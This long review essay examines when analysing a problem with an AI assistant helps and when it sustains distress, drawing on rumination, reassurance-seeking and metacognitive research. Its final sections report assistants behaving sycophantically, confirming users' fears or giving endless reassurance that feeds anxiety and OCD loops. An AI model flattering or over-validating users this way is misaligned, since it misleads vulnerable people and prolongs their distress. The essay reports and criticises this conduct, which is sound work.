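# Can AI assistants tell when problem-solving is sustaining a user's distress?

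## Why thinking about a problem can keep distress going

Some people ask an AI assistant about a problem when repeatedly analyzing it is part of what keeps them distressed. An assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot that nobody built or approved as a treatment. Maya, an invented user, has emailed her manager and is afraid the email sounded rude. She has asked an assistant about it five times, in slightly different ways, and each time the assistant has gone through the wording and told her it reads as polite. She is now asking again, and a sixth analysis might help her or might help keep her distressed.

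Clinical psychologists debated versions of this question long before chatbots existed. Their answers depend on distinguishing four activities that can look identical in a chat.

### Rumination, worry, reassurance seeking and problem-solving

Rumination is repetitive, mostly passive thinking about one's distress and its causes and consequences, usually about the past. Maya is ruminating when she asks, "Why do I always come across like this?" Worry is repetitive thinking about what might go wrong in the future, as in "What if she brings it up in my review?" The umbrella term for both is repetitive negative thinking. The two are closely related, as Anyan, Morote and Hjemdal (2020) point out in *Temporal and Reciprocal Relations Between Worry and Rumination*, but worry focuses on anticipated threats, while rumination focuses on self-worth, loss and failure.

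Some kinds of rumination are better than others. *Maladaptive Rumination as a Transdiagnostic Mediator of Vulnerability and Outcome in Psychopathology* (Luca, 2019), a review of the research, separates brooding, in which a person passively compares how things are with how they ought to be, from reflection, a deliberate attempt to step back and understand. Questionnaires can score the two separately, but in practice each can set off the other, and Luca concedes that it is hard to say where the useful kind ends.

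Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a feared thing is untrue, in order to reduce anxiety. An example is "Are you sure it wasn't rude?" Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, contrast it with support seeking, in which the person wants encouragement or help coping with the feeling, not confirmation that the danger is unreal. Someone seeking support might say, "I feel awful about this and I need to get through the afternoon."

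Problem-solving means defining a problem, listing options, choosing one, acting on it and checking the result. For example, suppose someone like Maya sent the same email, but her manager has started a disciplinary process, and she asks the assistant what to put in her written response. Writing the response is a task that she will eventually finish.

Worry and problem-solving have the same aim. *Generalized anxiety disorder and online intelligence* reports that the clinical psychologist Adrian Wells defines worry as long chains of negative, mostly verbal thoughts aimed at solving a problem. Worrying therefore feels like working on the problem, even though the person doesn't choose a solution, act on it or check the result.

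### Wells's metacognitive model

When Wells and a co-author published their model in 1994, most theories traced emotional disorder to the content of people's beliefs or to automatic biases. In *Breaking the Cybernetic Code* (2019), Wells objects that a belief such as "I'm a failure as a mother" cannot explain why a woman goes on analysing her failures, because she still has some choice about whether to continue. He proposes that metacognitive beliefs, meaning beliefs about one's own thinking, make continuing seem like a good idea.

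The sequence starts with a trigger thought. *Metacognitive therapy for depression* (Hagen and Kennair, 2024) explains the model using a fictional patient whose trigger thought is "What's wrong with me?" Maya's is "That sounded rude." Thoughts like these are ordinary, and Wells expects them to pass if the person does nothing with them.

Maya holds a positive belief about analysis. She thinks that if she goes over the email carefully enough, she will know where she stands, so she treats a passing thought as a task. Wells's own example of such a belief is "Worrying means I'm always prepared." Hagen and Kennair add that patients are often only half aware of holding these beliefs.

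The result is what Wells calls the cognitive attentional syndrome: sustained worry or rumination, threat monitoring (scanning for signs of danger), and coping habits that backfire, such as avoidance or trying to push thoughts away. Each part supplies material for the others. When Maya goes over the email, she finds phrases that could be read two ways, and when she watches her manager for coolness, she notices a short reply or a closed door. Because she avoids her manager, they never have the ordinary conversation that might have settled the matter. Wells describes a depressed patient who thought, "I don't have the strength to cope." He analysed why, compared himself with other people, kept checking how tired he felt, criticised himself to get moving, and cut back his activity to save energy. Each response gave him more evidence of weakness.

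After enough hours of this, she forms a negative belief that the thinking is out of control or doing harm. Wells gives this belief more causal weight than the positive one. A person who thinks she cannot stop has little reason to try. She also starts watching her own mind for danger, so she now worries about worrying as well as about the email. *Assessing metacognitive beliefs about worry* describes the last step of the loop, in which she tries to suppress the thoughts, suppression keeps them going, and she takes the failure as proof that they are uncontrollable. The next trigger then frightens her more than the last one did.

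In the 2019 paper, Wells proposes a mental mechanism that could explain why the loop continues after Maya gets an answer. The mechanism compares the current state of thinking with a goal and repeats the operation while a gap remains. He likens it to having a word on the tip of the tongue, where the search continues after the person has stopped trying. Repetition is usually useful because it makes finding the word more likely. But if Maya's goal is to be certain that nobody thought badly of her, no reading of the email can give her that certainty, so the gap never closes. Wells presents this mechanism as a theoretical proposal, but it fits the way conversations like Maya's continue after good answers.

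The evidence for the wider model is decent but uneven. Wells cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which 3,772 patients held these beliefs more strongly than 3,376 healthy people did, especially the belief that worry is uncontrollable and dangerous. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,025 Chinese undergraduates in *The psychometric properties of positive and negative beliefs about the rumination scale* and found that positive and negative beliefs about rumination each correlated at about 0.5 with how much the students ruminated. Both correlations are substantial, but part of the second is almost automatic, because someone who ruminates a lot has good reason to agree that "ruminating is uncontrollable."

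Studies that follow people over time, or manipulate their metacognitive beliefs, give better evidence about cause. Anyan and colleagues surveyed Norwegian students twice, three months apart, and 241 answered both times. Rumination at the first survey predicted worry at the second only among students with stronger metacognitive beliefs, which is consistent with the model. But worry predicted later worry, and rumination predicted later rumination, in students with weaker beliefs too, so the habit can evidently last without strong beliefs.

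Wells also describes an experiment with a fake EEG machine. Researchers told some volunteers that the machine would detect the thought "apple" and give another participant an electric shock unless the volunteer pressed a button within two seconds. Other volunteers heard only that the machine could detect the thought. Those who believed their thought was dangerous had more intrusive thoughts and felt worse. This supports the claim about negative beliefs, but the experiment did not test the claim that faith in analysis starts the process, which matters most for Maya's sixth request.

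### The struggle against feelings, and the reward of relief

Theorists of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to make room for unwanted thoughts and feelings while acting on their values, explain distress differently. *The Impact of the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak on the Psychological Flexibility*, a study of Italian patients, summarizes their core claim that suffering comes mainly from attempts to avoid unwanted inner experience, and from the loss of personally meaningful activity that follows. ACT therapists call this avoidance "experiential avoidance."

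A second idea, cognitive fusion, explains why the avoidance is so hard to stop. A person in a state of fusion responds to her thoughts as if they were the situation itself. Maya treats "she thinks I'm rude" as a fact, and the feeling that comes with it seems like something she has to get rid of before she can do anything else, so she analyses the email. This can backfire, because deliberate attempts to control thoughts may make them more frequent and more intense, an assumption that *Spanish Adaptation of the Experiential Approach Scale (EAS)* attributes to ACT and related therapies. While she is typing to the assistant, she is also not finishing her work, eating with her colleagues or talking to her manager. Her life narrows as she does more to keep the feeling away, which is easy to miss in a transcript.

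The behavioural account of reassurance is older and simpler. When Maya is anxious and asks for reassurance, the answer brings relief, which makes her more likely to ask the next time she is anxious. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* adds that reassurance lowers anxiety only temporarily and keeps the person from learning that the feared consequence would not have happened anyway. If Maya had waited until Thursday without asking, she might have found that nothing happened, or that she could bear not knowing.

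Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed 20 people who sought reassurance excessively, ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and ten with health anxiety. Both groups consistently said the benefit was brief. One woman described leaving the doctor's consulting room and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked. Eight people in each group sought reassurance daily. When nobody would reassure them, all of them typically became more fearful, and most kept asking or found someone else to ask. Relatives and friends can become part of the ritual by answering again and again, which clinicians call accommodation.

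Two of the findings complicate the simple account of the cycle. All ten people with OCD usually felt better after reassurance, but only half of the ten with health anxiety did, and the other half kept asking anyway. Relief cannot be what rewards their asking, unless occasional relief or the hope of it is enough. Seven of the ten with health anxiety also could not recall ever seeking support as opposed to reassurance, and five of them saw no difference between the two. A user like Maya may sincerely regard the sixth analysis as support. However, the participants had a diagnosis and were recruited because their reassurance seeking was excessive, and nothing in Maya's messages so far shows that she resembles them.

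### Where the three accounts part company

All three give different reasons to be suspicious of the sixth analysis, and they point to different remedies. Wells would dispute Maya's beliefs about thinking, such as the belief that she can't stop, but not her thought about the email, because disputing that thought is more of the same processing. An ACT therapist need not dispute either. According to *A randomised wait-list controlled clinical trial*, the protocol for a trial of ACT in people with diabetes, what matters in ACT is whether thoughts are useful for living a better life, and their content does not need to change. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for people with acquired brain injury* puts well-being ahead of fewer symptoms as the goal, and acknowledges that a patient's bleak thoughts are often realistic.

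The behavioural account focuses on the exchange itself: what Maya asks, what reply she gets, and how she feels a minute later. It is the easiest of the three to apply to a chat log, where her values and her beliefs about thinking may never come up. It is also the narrowest, because it explains little about a person who broods alone all evening without asking anyone anything.

### The case for taking the problem at face value

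Many therapists would object to this argument. Aaron Beck's cognitive therapy holds that the content of thoughts matters. In this view, anxious people overestimate danger, depressed people judge themselves and their prospects too harshly, and both can improve by testing those judgements against evidence. Wells contrasts the two approaches using a patient who feels a failure. A cognitive therapist asks, "What is the evidence you are a failure?", while a metacognitive therapist asks, "What's the point in analyzing your failures?" The cognitive therapist's question is worth answering at least once, because Maya may have misjudged her own tone, and one honest look at the email could correct the mistake. By the sixth request, a good cognitive therapist would probably also have moved on, to whatever makes one curt email feel like a catastrophe.

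Problem-solving therapists also object, arguing that distress often lasts because real problems stay unsolved. They think many people need to get better at solving problems, so they teach the steps and have patients practise. Some research on rumination supports their view. Luca reports that ruminators tend to see a problem as too difficult and to doubt their ability to deal with it. Depressed people also tend to remember the past in general terms, but working out what to do requires recalling specific events. Someone may keep ruminating partly because she doesn't know how to take the next step, in which case showing her how would be the kindest way to help her stop.

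Luca also thinks that deliberate, controlled reflection can aid insight and problem-solving. Hagen and Kennair see little evidence that rumination has any adaptive value, but by rumination in depression they mean brooding specifically, which Luca also considers harmful, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. It is still unclear how much careful thinking a given person can do before it becomes harmful.

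The twin with the disciplinary process is the hardest case for the three accounts. Her fear is accurate, and she needs to know what the allegation is, when her response is due and who can accompany her to a meeting. A reply that treated her questions as symptoms would leave her worse prepared. But people facing a real threat can still get caught in the loop. *The Association of Metacognitive Beliefs With Emotional Distress After Diagnosis of Cancer* applies Wells's model to people whose danger is real. Distress comes and goes for most of them, but the model predicts that it persists in those who believe, for instance, that worrying about recurrence will help them catch it early. Similarly, the twin can need help with her written response in the afternoon and be ruminating about it by midnight.

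### How many people bring distress to an assistant

Recent estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support run from 3% to 35%, largely because researchers have asked different people different questions. The firmest comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots this way. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, which uses the same survey, puts the share at 20% of adults aged 18 to 29, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so roughly one chatbot user in five uses them for emotional support.

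Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates of AI use. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as have almost half of users in severe distress. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda et al., 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel that was not nationally representative. It found that 35% used AI tools for mental health concerns, defined broadly to include personal difficulties, at least one day in a typical week. Respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of doing so, after adjustment for other characteristics.

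Estimates for teenagers differ widely. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 3% among adolescents surveyed in England, while *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports almost one in five adolescents.

The closest evidence on how many of these people are in Maya's position comes from Ueda and colleagues' survey. Heavy users made up 5.5% of respondents, a group that included people who used AI for an hour or more a day, three or four days a week. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being in that group. But the survey measured use only in days and minutes, so its data don't show whether someone spent an hour on five different problems or on one email.

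## When analysis solves a problem and when it prolongs distress

A person who spends an hour a day on one email may be dwelling on it or drafting an answer to a disciplinary charge. An assistant needs a criterion that separates the two cases. The topic is the same in both, and distress doesn't separate them because the person answering the charge has more reason to be upset. The number of requests is a weak guide, because someone writing a difficult statement may reasonably want ten drafts.

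Psychologists have studied the thinking itself to learn how analysis that solves a problem differs from analysis that prolongs distress. Since about 1990, they have had people ruminate for a few minutes at a time and measured the effects on their mood and problem-solving ability.

### Eight minutes of rumination

Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, whose theory started this line of research, held that rumination prolongs a depressed mood and distraction shortens it. In the standard test, participants spend eight minutes concentrating on 45 short prompts. The rumination prompts are about feelings and the self, for example "why your body feels this way" and "why you turned out this way." The distraction prompts are about things outside the person, such as clouds, the Mona Lisa's expression or the shine on a trumpet. The rumination prompts include no instruction to think about anything bad, and judges in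 a normal mood rated the two sets as equally neutral.

*Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood* (Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema, 1998) used the task with students who had scored either fairly high or very low on a depression questionnaire. In the first experiment, 72 students rated their sadness and depression on a nine-point scale before and after the task. Among the high scorers, depressed mood rose by 0.86 points in those who ruminated and fell by 0.95 in those who distracted themselves. In two further experiments, with 49 and 72 students, it rose by 0.42 and 1.05 after rumination and fell by about half a point after distraction. Among the low scorers, which task they did made no significant difference.

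Rumination also affected what the low-mood students remembered. In one experiment, students described two happy and two unhappy memories, and judges who did not know which task each student had done rated the low-mood ruminators' memories, even the happy ones, as the most negative. In another, low-mood ruminators were the only group to say that bad events happened to them more often than good ones. If Maya is low when she asks "Why do I always come across like this?", the incidents she remembers will be skewed toward the negative, and so will any analysis based on them.

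The effects on problem-solving are closer to Maya's situation. Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2003), in *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination*, review experiments in which students imagined problems such as "a friend seems to be avoiding you" and wrote down the steps they would take. Low-mood students who had just ruminated proposed less effective solutions than low-mood students who had distracted themselves. The distracted group did about as well as students who were not in a low mood. In another experiment, low-mood ruminators thought of sensible solutions to their own problems, such as studying harder or spending less, but were less likely to carry them out. An assistant could presumably help Maya reach a good plan and still leave her less likely to act on it.

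The order of events may also matter. UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment by K. Lira Yoon and Jutta Joormann, who put participants in a bad mood with a film clip. Those who distracted themselves right afterwards were better able to move on to solutions, even if they ruminated later. Lyubomirsky and Tkach similarly advise lifting the mood first, then working on the problem if it still needs work.

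Most of this research used students with raised depression scores, not patients. Donaldson and Lam (2004) made the same comparison in patients with major depression in *Rumination, mood and social problem-solving in major depression*. *Is Trait Rumination Associated with the Ability to Generate Effective Problem Solving* lists their study among those in which ruminating for eight minutes worsened mood and distraction improved it.

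### What the experiments leave open

The usual design compares rumination with distraction and has no neutral group, so part of the difference between the groups comes from distraction improving mood. A few studies did include a control condition, such as sitting quietly, and *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms*, a systematic review, reports that distraction reduced depressed mood more than the control did. This is good evidence that distraction helps, but weaker evidence of how much harm the rumination prompts do, because a depressed person left to sit quietly may well ruminate without prompting.

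The effect has been reliable, with one exception. Egan and Smith (2020), in *Rumination Versus Distraction*, counted 16 earlier samples across seven reports. Rumination and distraction had led to different moods in every low-mood sample and in none of the others. Egan and Smith then tried the task with 133 people who had each brought a friend. The friends watched upsetting film clips together and then went to separate rooms, where one of them did the task. Mood did not differ significantly between rumination and distraction, even among the 27 participants whose scores suggested possible depression. Egan and Smith think the friend's presence may have changed how people handled their feelings. They also say that other failures may have gone unpublished.

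Eight minutes is also a short time, and to study longer periods researchers have to follow people who say they tend to ruminate. Lyubomirsky and Tkach describe a study of Stanford students who happened to fill in a questionnaire two weeks before the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Those who tended to ruminate were more depressed ten days and seven weeks after it, even allowing for their mood beforehand. But *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a review by Nolen-Hoeksema and two colleagues, concludes that rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than it predicts how long depression lasts. The claim that rumination *prolongs* distress is therefore better supported over minutes than over months.

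For an assistant's purposes, though, the main limitation is what rumination was compared with. When Lyubomirsky and her colleagues had low-mood students ruminate aloud, the students talked about real problems, including falling grades, money and family conflicts, and mostly blamed themselves for them, while the comparison group thought about clouds. An experiment like this can show that dwelling on a problem is worse than leaving it alone for a while, but not whether a better way of thinking about the same problem would have helped.

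### Abstract and concrete thinking

Edward Watkins, a clinical psychologist at the University of Exeter, has spent much of his career on that missing comparison. He proposes that repeated thinking about a difficulty does harm when it is abstract and is more likely to help when it is concrete. People thinking abstractly ask why something happened and what it means, while people thinking concretely ask how it happened and what to do next. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking.

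Watkins (2011), in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, explains the difference with the example of locking a door, which a person can think of as "maintaining security" or as "turning a key." People pursue a broad goal by breaking it into narrower ones until they reach something they can physically do. For Maya, being a considerate colleague might mean being friendly in writing, and then adding a line of thanks to her next email. If she only asks whether she is a considerate person, she can see a gap between how she is and how she wants to be, but has no action that would close it. This resembles Wells's account of a mental search that continues while a gap remains, but it also explains why some gaps stay open.

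According to Watkins, abstract thinking helps people keep working toward long-term goals and find alternatives when one approach fails. For example, a person who can't finish a poem but whose real aim is "to be creative" can play some music instead. Abstract thinking can also settle a conflict between two rules, such as always telling the truth and never upsetting anyone, by considering the purpose behind both. He expects it to cause problems when a task is difficult, unfamiliar or upsetting. Healthy people tend to switch to practical details in those situations, but he argues that people with depression and several anxiety disorders often don't.

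*Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* (Winchell and Ezawa, 2025) describes how Watkins and Moulds tested the proposal. They randomly assigned depressed participants to ruminate in one style or the other, then gave them social problems to solve. Participants in the concrete condition produced more solutions, and judges rated those solutions as more effective. Both styles, however, led to negative mood and self-focus.

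*Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* (Leigh, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments with pupils aged 11 to 16 at a South London school. The researchers screened 497 pupils for symptoms of depression and invited those who scored in the top and bottom quarters. Each pupil practised one style of thinking for eight minutes, applying it to two imagined mishaps, such as forgetting an important piece of schoolwork, and two real events from the past week that had made them sad. A prompt card listed questions such as "why did this happen to me?" or "what did I notice?"

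In the first experiment, 95 pupils kept to their assigned style while explaining how they would get from the start of a social problem to a given happy ending. The four problems included a dispute with a teacher or with friends. Pupils thinking concretely gave about 19 steps in total, compared with 15 for those thinking abstractly. The concrete thinkers' solutions also scored higher for effectiveness, at about 4.7 per problem on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9. In the second experiment, 81 pupils listed good and bad things that might happen to them over the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. Abstract thinkers listed more bad events than concrete thinkers, but not fewer good ones. Changes in mood did not explain either result, and sadness did not differ significantly between the two styles.

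These are fairly large differences for eight minutes of practice, but the experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether concrete thinking helped, abstract thinking hurt, or both. The researcher who scored all the solutions knew which style each pupil had used, although a second scorer who did not know scored a fifth of them and agreed closely. The test also rewards listing steps, which may explain some of the concrete group's advantage. The effect appeared in pupils with few symptoms as well as in those with many. Leigh and colleagues had not expected this, because in adults it had appeared only in people who were already low.

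Evidence from daily life is consistent with this. Watkins reports a study in which 31 students recorded their thoughts and mood when prompted eight times a day for a week. Self-focus was associated with negative mood only when the thinking was abstract. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show whether the thinking affected the mood or the mood affected the thinking. Moberly and Watkins, in *Ruminative self-focus and negative affect*, used the same schedule with 93 adults and collected nearly 4,000 sets of ratings. People who were focusing on their feelings and problems at one prompt tended to feel worse at the next, and people who felt worse at one prompt tended to have this focus at the next. Maya's mood may therefore be a cause of her questions as much as a result of them.

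It is less clear whether concrete thinking makes people feel better. *Effects of abstract versus concrete rumination about anger on affect* calls the experimental results on mood "somewhat mixed." In one experiment it cites, students who thought concretely about a recent failure felt better afterwards, while those who thought abstractly did not. Watkins and Moulds found no such benefit, and neither did the London studies. Clinicians have since built a treatment around practising concrete thinking, but the laboratory evidence alone supports concrete thinking more strongly for solving problems than for relieving distress.

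Imagining how a problem will turn out can also affect how well people solve it. Noreen and Dritschel (*In the here and now*, 2022) gave 36 depressed and 43 non-depressed students problems such as a supervisor finding fault with their work. For some problems, the students first listed what would follow if the matter stayed unresolved, and for others, what would follow if it were resolved. The depressed students then did worse than the others on the problems they had imagined unresolved, but not on those they had imagined resolved. Their difficulty came from imagining that the problem would persist, not from asking "what if?" in general.

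### When asking "why" helps

A second group of researchers has found that abstract "why" questions can help, so an assistant can't simply steer people away from them. Ozlem Ayduk and Ethan Kross asked people to analyse upsetting experiences either while reliving them or from an observer's point of view. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* (Cova, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reviews both research programmes. People who took the observer's view had less negative emotion at the time and later, ruminated less and had lower blood pressure. Studies of people with major depression gave similar results.

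Ayduk and Kross recommend asking why, provided the person steps back first, whereas Watkins recommends asking how. Cova and colleagues call the contradiction disconcerting and note that neither side has tested its proposal against the other's. Part of the problem is that Watkins's concrete thinking includes both attending closely to an experience as it unfolds and working out what to do about it, which are rather different activities.

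The two findings may be compatible if what matters is the kind of answer the question invites. Suppose Maya asks why she wrote such a curt email, and remembers that she had six minutes before a meeting. This is an ordinary answer, and a colleague looking on would probably have given the same one. If she instead asks, "Why do I always come across like this?", she is treating one email as evidence about her whole character. That question has no ordinary answer, and each reply can prompt another "but why?" This reading is an inference from the two lines of research, and no experiment has tested it directly.

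The distinction between brooding and reflection also counts against a blanket rule. In Moberly and Watkins's study, people who scored higher on brooding had worse mood over the week, but people who scored higher on reflection did not. This makes reflection less harmful than brooding, but it doesn't show that reflection helps. Cova and colleagues note that reflection has not been linked to positive outcomes such as growth after a traumatic event, and that some studies found it harmful, though less so than brooding. They attribute this partly to the questionnaire, which is based on an underdeveloped idea of reflection.

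The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002 for friends' habit of going over problems together at length, speculating about causes and dwelling on bad feelings. Rose found that young people who did this more had closer friendships but also more depression and anxiety. In a study published in 2007, Rose and two colleagues followed 813 children and adolescents for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both sexes, but rising depression and anxiety only for girls. Friends who talk a problem through may also solve it, but feeling close or understood is poor evidence that a conversation is helping, because the same conversation can lead to both closeness and low mood.

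### Whether the thinking reaches a decision

In most of these studies, the harmful kind of thinking doesn't lead to a decision. Winchell and Ezawa describe an experiment in which abstract rumination made people decide more slowly and find decisions harder, but only if they already had raised symptoms of depression. In their own surveys of 412 students and 258 other adults, abstract rumination was more strongly associated with depressive symptoms in people who find decisions stressful. Among the 258 adults, concrete rumination was associated with fewer symptoms, again most strongly in indecisive people. Participants completed the questionnaires only once, so the surveys can't show whether indecision makes rumination worse or depression makes people indecisive.

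Using problem-solving strategies is not enough, however. The longitudinal study *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?* found that people who scored higher on "rational problem solving" later had more trouble with other people. The scale measures how often someone uses these strategies, not how well, and the researchers suggest that some high scorers may be wearing out those around them by seeking too much reassurance or information. A person can define the problem, gather facts and list options indefinitely. Maya has gathered five assessments of one email without choosing to do anything about it.

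### What the person can change

Even good problem-solving is the wrong response to a problem that has no available solution. *Emotion Regulation Predicts Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* gives rejection by peers, poor body image and memories of past events as examples of distress that problem-solving often can't address. Psychologists who study coping use the term "goodness of fit" for the general principle that it makes sense for a person to change a stressful situation if she can control its source, and more sense to change how she responds if she can't.

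Troy, Shallcross and Mauss tested part of this idea in 2013 with 170 people who had recently been through stressful events. They measured how good each person was at reappraisal, which means reducing an emotion by thinking differently about its cause. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if it was controllable. One explanation is that people who can make themselves feel better about a fixable problem have less reason to fix it.

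Haines and colleagues (2016) later looked for the same pattern in daily life by repeatedly asking people what they were dealing with and how. People with greater well-being used reappraisal more in situations they felt they couldn't control, and less in situations they felt they could. Both studies are correlational and concern reappraisal, so they don't show that helping someone accept a hopeless situation, or act on a hopeful one, would improve their well-being. They do suggest that soothing a person can have a downside when something useful can be done.

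How much control a person has over a problem is rarely fixed. Maya can't change the wording of an email she has sent, but she can still speak to her manager. Her twin has a great deal to decide until she submits her written response, and perhaps very little between then and the hearing, so her control over the same disciplinary process can change in an afternoon.

### A criterion for the assistant

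These findings suggest judging a line of thought by its style, by whether it is moving toward a decision, and by whether the person can change what she is thinking about. The evidence is strongest for style because it includes randomised experiments, although most of those used invented problems. The evidence for the other two is largely correlational. This combination of criteria does not come from conversations with chatbots, so designers should treat it as a reasonable starting hypothesis.

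An assistant needs all three because any one of them can mislead on its own. If Maya asks whether "as I mentioned" sounds ruder than "as I said," her question is very concrete, but she has already sent the email and no decision depends on the answer. If her twin asks what she really wants from this job, the question is abstract, but the answer may determine whether she fights the charge or negotiates a way out. If Maya asks whether to say something to her manager tomorrow, and how to begin, she is still talking about the same email, but now she has a choice to make and a way to carry it out.

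## How conversations with an assistant can sustain worry

Without an assistant, Maya could still worry about an email and ask a friend whether it sounded rude or search the web for advice on tone. Worried people did both long before assistants existed. An assistant changes the kind of answer she gets and how often she can get it.

A friend might take an hour to reply, and by then Maya may be thinking about something else. The friend doesn't know her manager, so the reply will probably be vague ("I'm sure it's fine"), and after the third or fourth time the friend will want to change the subject. A search engine responds at once, as often as she likes, but it mostly offers general advice about emails and doesn't assess hers. An assistant combines the speed of a search engine with something close to a friend's attention. Maya can paste in the whole email at two in the morning, ask about the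 phrase that frightens her and read a detailed answer a few seconds later. The assistant will probably still sound patient the sixth time she asks.

Assistants also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers tune models on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) cites research that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable.

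If Maya writes, "It's fine, isn't it?", an agreeable assistant will tend to confirm that it is, but if she writes, "I think that was rude," it may find something rude. Rewording the question five times could therefore produce five slightly different verdicts, and the differences give her something new to analyse.

An assistant's agreement can also keep a user from resolving a conflict. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, review research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced of their own position and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. If Maya's email really was curt, repeated assurances that it wasn't might discourage her from making the short apology that would have settled the matter.

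### Golden and Aboujaoude's model

In 2026, Ashley Golden and Elias Aboujaoude published a model of how general-purpose chatbots can keep OCD and anxiety disorders going. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who treats both at Stanford, explained their thinking to Stephanie Hepburn in the podcast episode *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*

The process starts with a doubt, such as whether the stove is off. A therapist would limit how much reassurance the patient sought so that she could learn to calm the anxiety without it, but a chatbot gives her as much as she asks for. The relief fades, as it does after reassurance from people, and the next time she has a doubt, only an equally fast answer will calm her.

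This is a form of avoidance, even when someone like Maya discusses her fear at length, because she is still avoiding the period of not knowing.

Aboujaoude thinks embarrassment normally limits how often people ask for reassurance. A partner asked about the stove three or four times will eventually stop answering, and by then asking feels awkward. Asking a chatbot doesn't feel awkward, so the conversation can go on for as long as the user wants.

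His other main example involves hardly any reassurance. One patient used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip to be sure he had the best route, departure time, connection and price. Now that he uses chatbots, he spends 10 to 12. Every answer may have been accurate, but he could always compare another option, and there was no travel agent who might lose patience with him. A designer who checked an assistant only for soothing replies would miss this pattern.

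These are one clinician's impressions of people who came to him for treatment. Aboujaoude believes such effects are far more common than the suicides and psychoses that reach the news. But he may be overestimating the scale, because he also says over 70% of the population seem to use chatbots for emotional support, while Pew's survey found that one in ten US adults do. He suspects chatbots can cause anxiety in people who never had it before, and his group is still studying this.

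Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in an opinion article, *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*. They add that people may come to tolerate less anxiety as relief becomes easier to get, although they expect this mainly in people who habitually use AI for comfort. Their agreement with Golden and Aboujaoude is only modest support, because both arguments rest on the same older theory of how reassurance rewards people for asking for it.

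### Therapeutic friction

Zaboski and his co-authors in Yale's psychiatry department approach the question through exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. Patients deliberately face what frightens them without performing the rituals that usually bring relief. Earlier theorists stressed that fear wears off with exposure. Many theorists now think patients keep the old fear but learn a second, safer association that competes with it. To learn it, they have to predict something bad, stay uncertain for long enough, and notice that something different happens.

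If Maya expects her manager to be cold to her at a meeting, but questions the assistant until the fear goes away, she arrives with little of that expectation left to test. She then learns less from a friendly greeting than she could have.

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning requires. They treat friction as a property of a person's surroundings, not of the person. Maya may be quite capable of tolerating doubt, but she gets no practice if something answers every question the moment she asks it. How much friction her surroundings provide depends on:

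- how quickly an answer arrives
- whether it settles the doubt or only qualifies it
- how closely it fits her particular fear
- what it costs her to get
- how many times she can get it before the source refuses

They expect chatbots to reduce friction in three ways. One is by making reassurance seem unusually certain. This makes it a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated trigger that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A relative who is asked "Are my hands clean?" knows only so much and may hesitate, but a chatbot often answers without hesitating, and the patient can reword the question or regenerate the reply until it fits the doubt exactly.

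A sycophantic chatbot also offers less resistance to worry, because it can confirm a fear while appearing to soothe it. If a patient asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle, the chatbot may accept the premise, list some very unlikely ways it could happen, and add comforting words. This makes the patient's prediction seem reasonable, whereas a skilled clinician would try to arrange an experience that contradicted it.

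Finally, a chatbot can take over the accommodating role that relatives often play. Relatives get tired or refuse, and a therapist can use family sessions to teach them to respond differently. A therapist can't teach a chatbot this way, and it doesn't reliably detect when its answers have become part of a ritual.

Zaboski and colleagues point out that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot. By their account, a chatbot that hedged more should do less. The amount of friction can also change without warning when a company updates its product. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a model update after users complained of excessive validation. More friction isn't always better, since never getting an answer wouldn't help Maya either.

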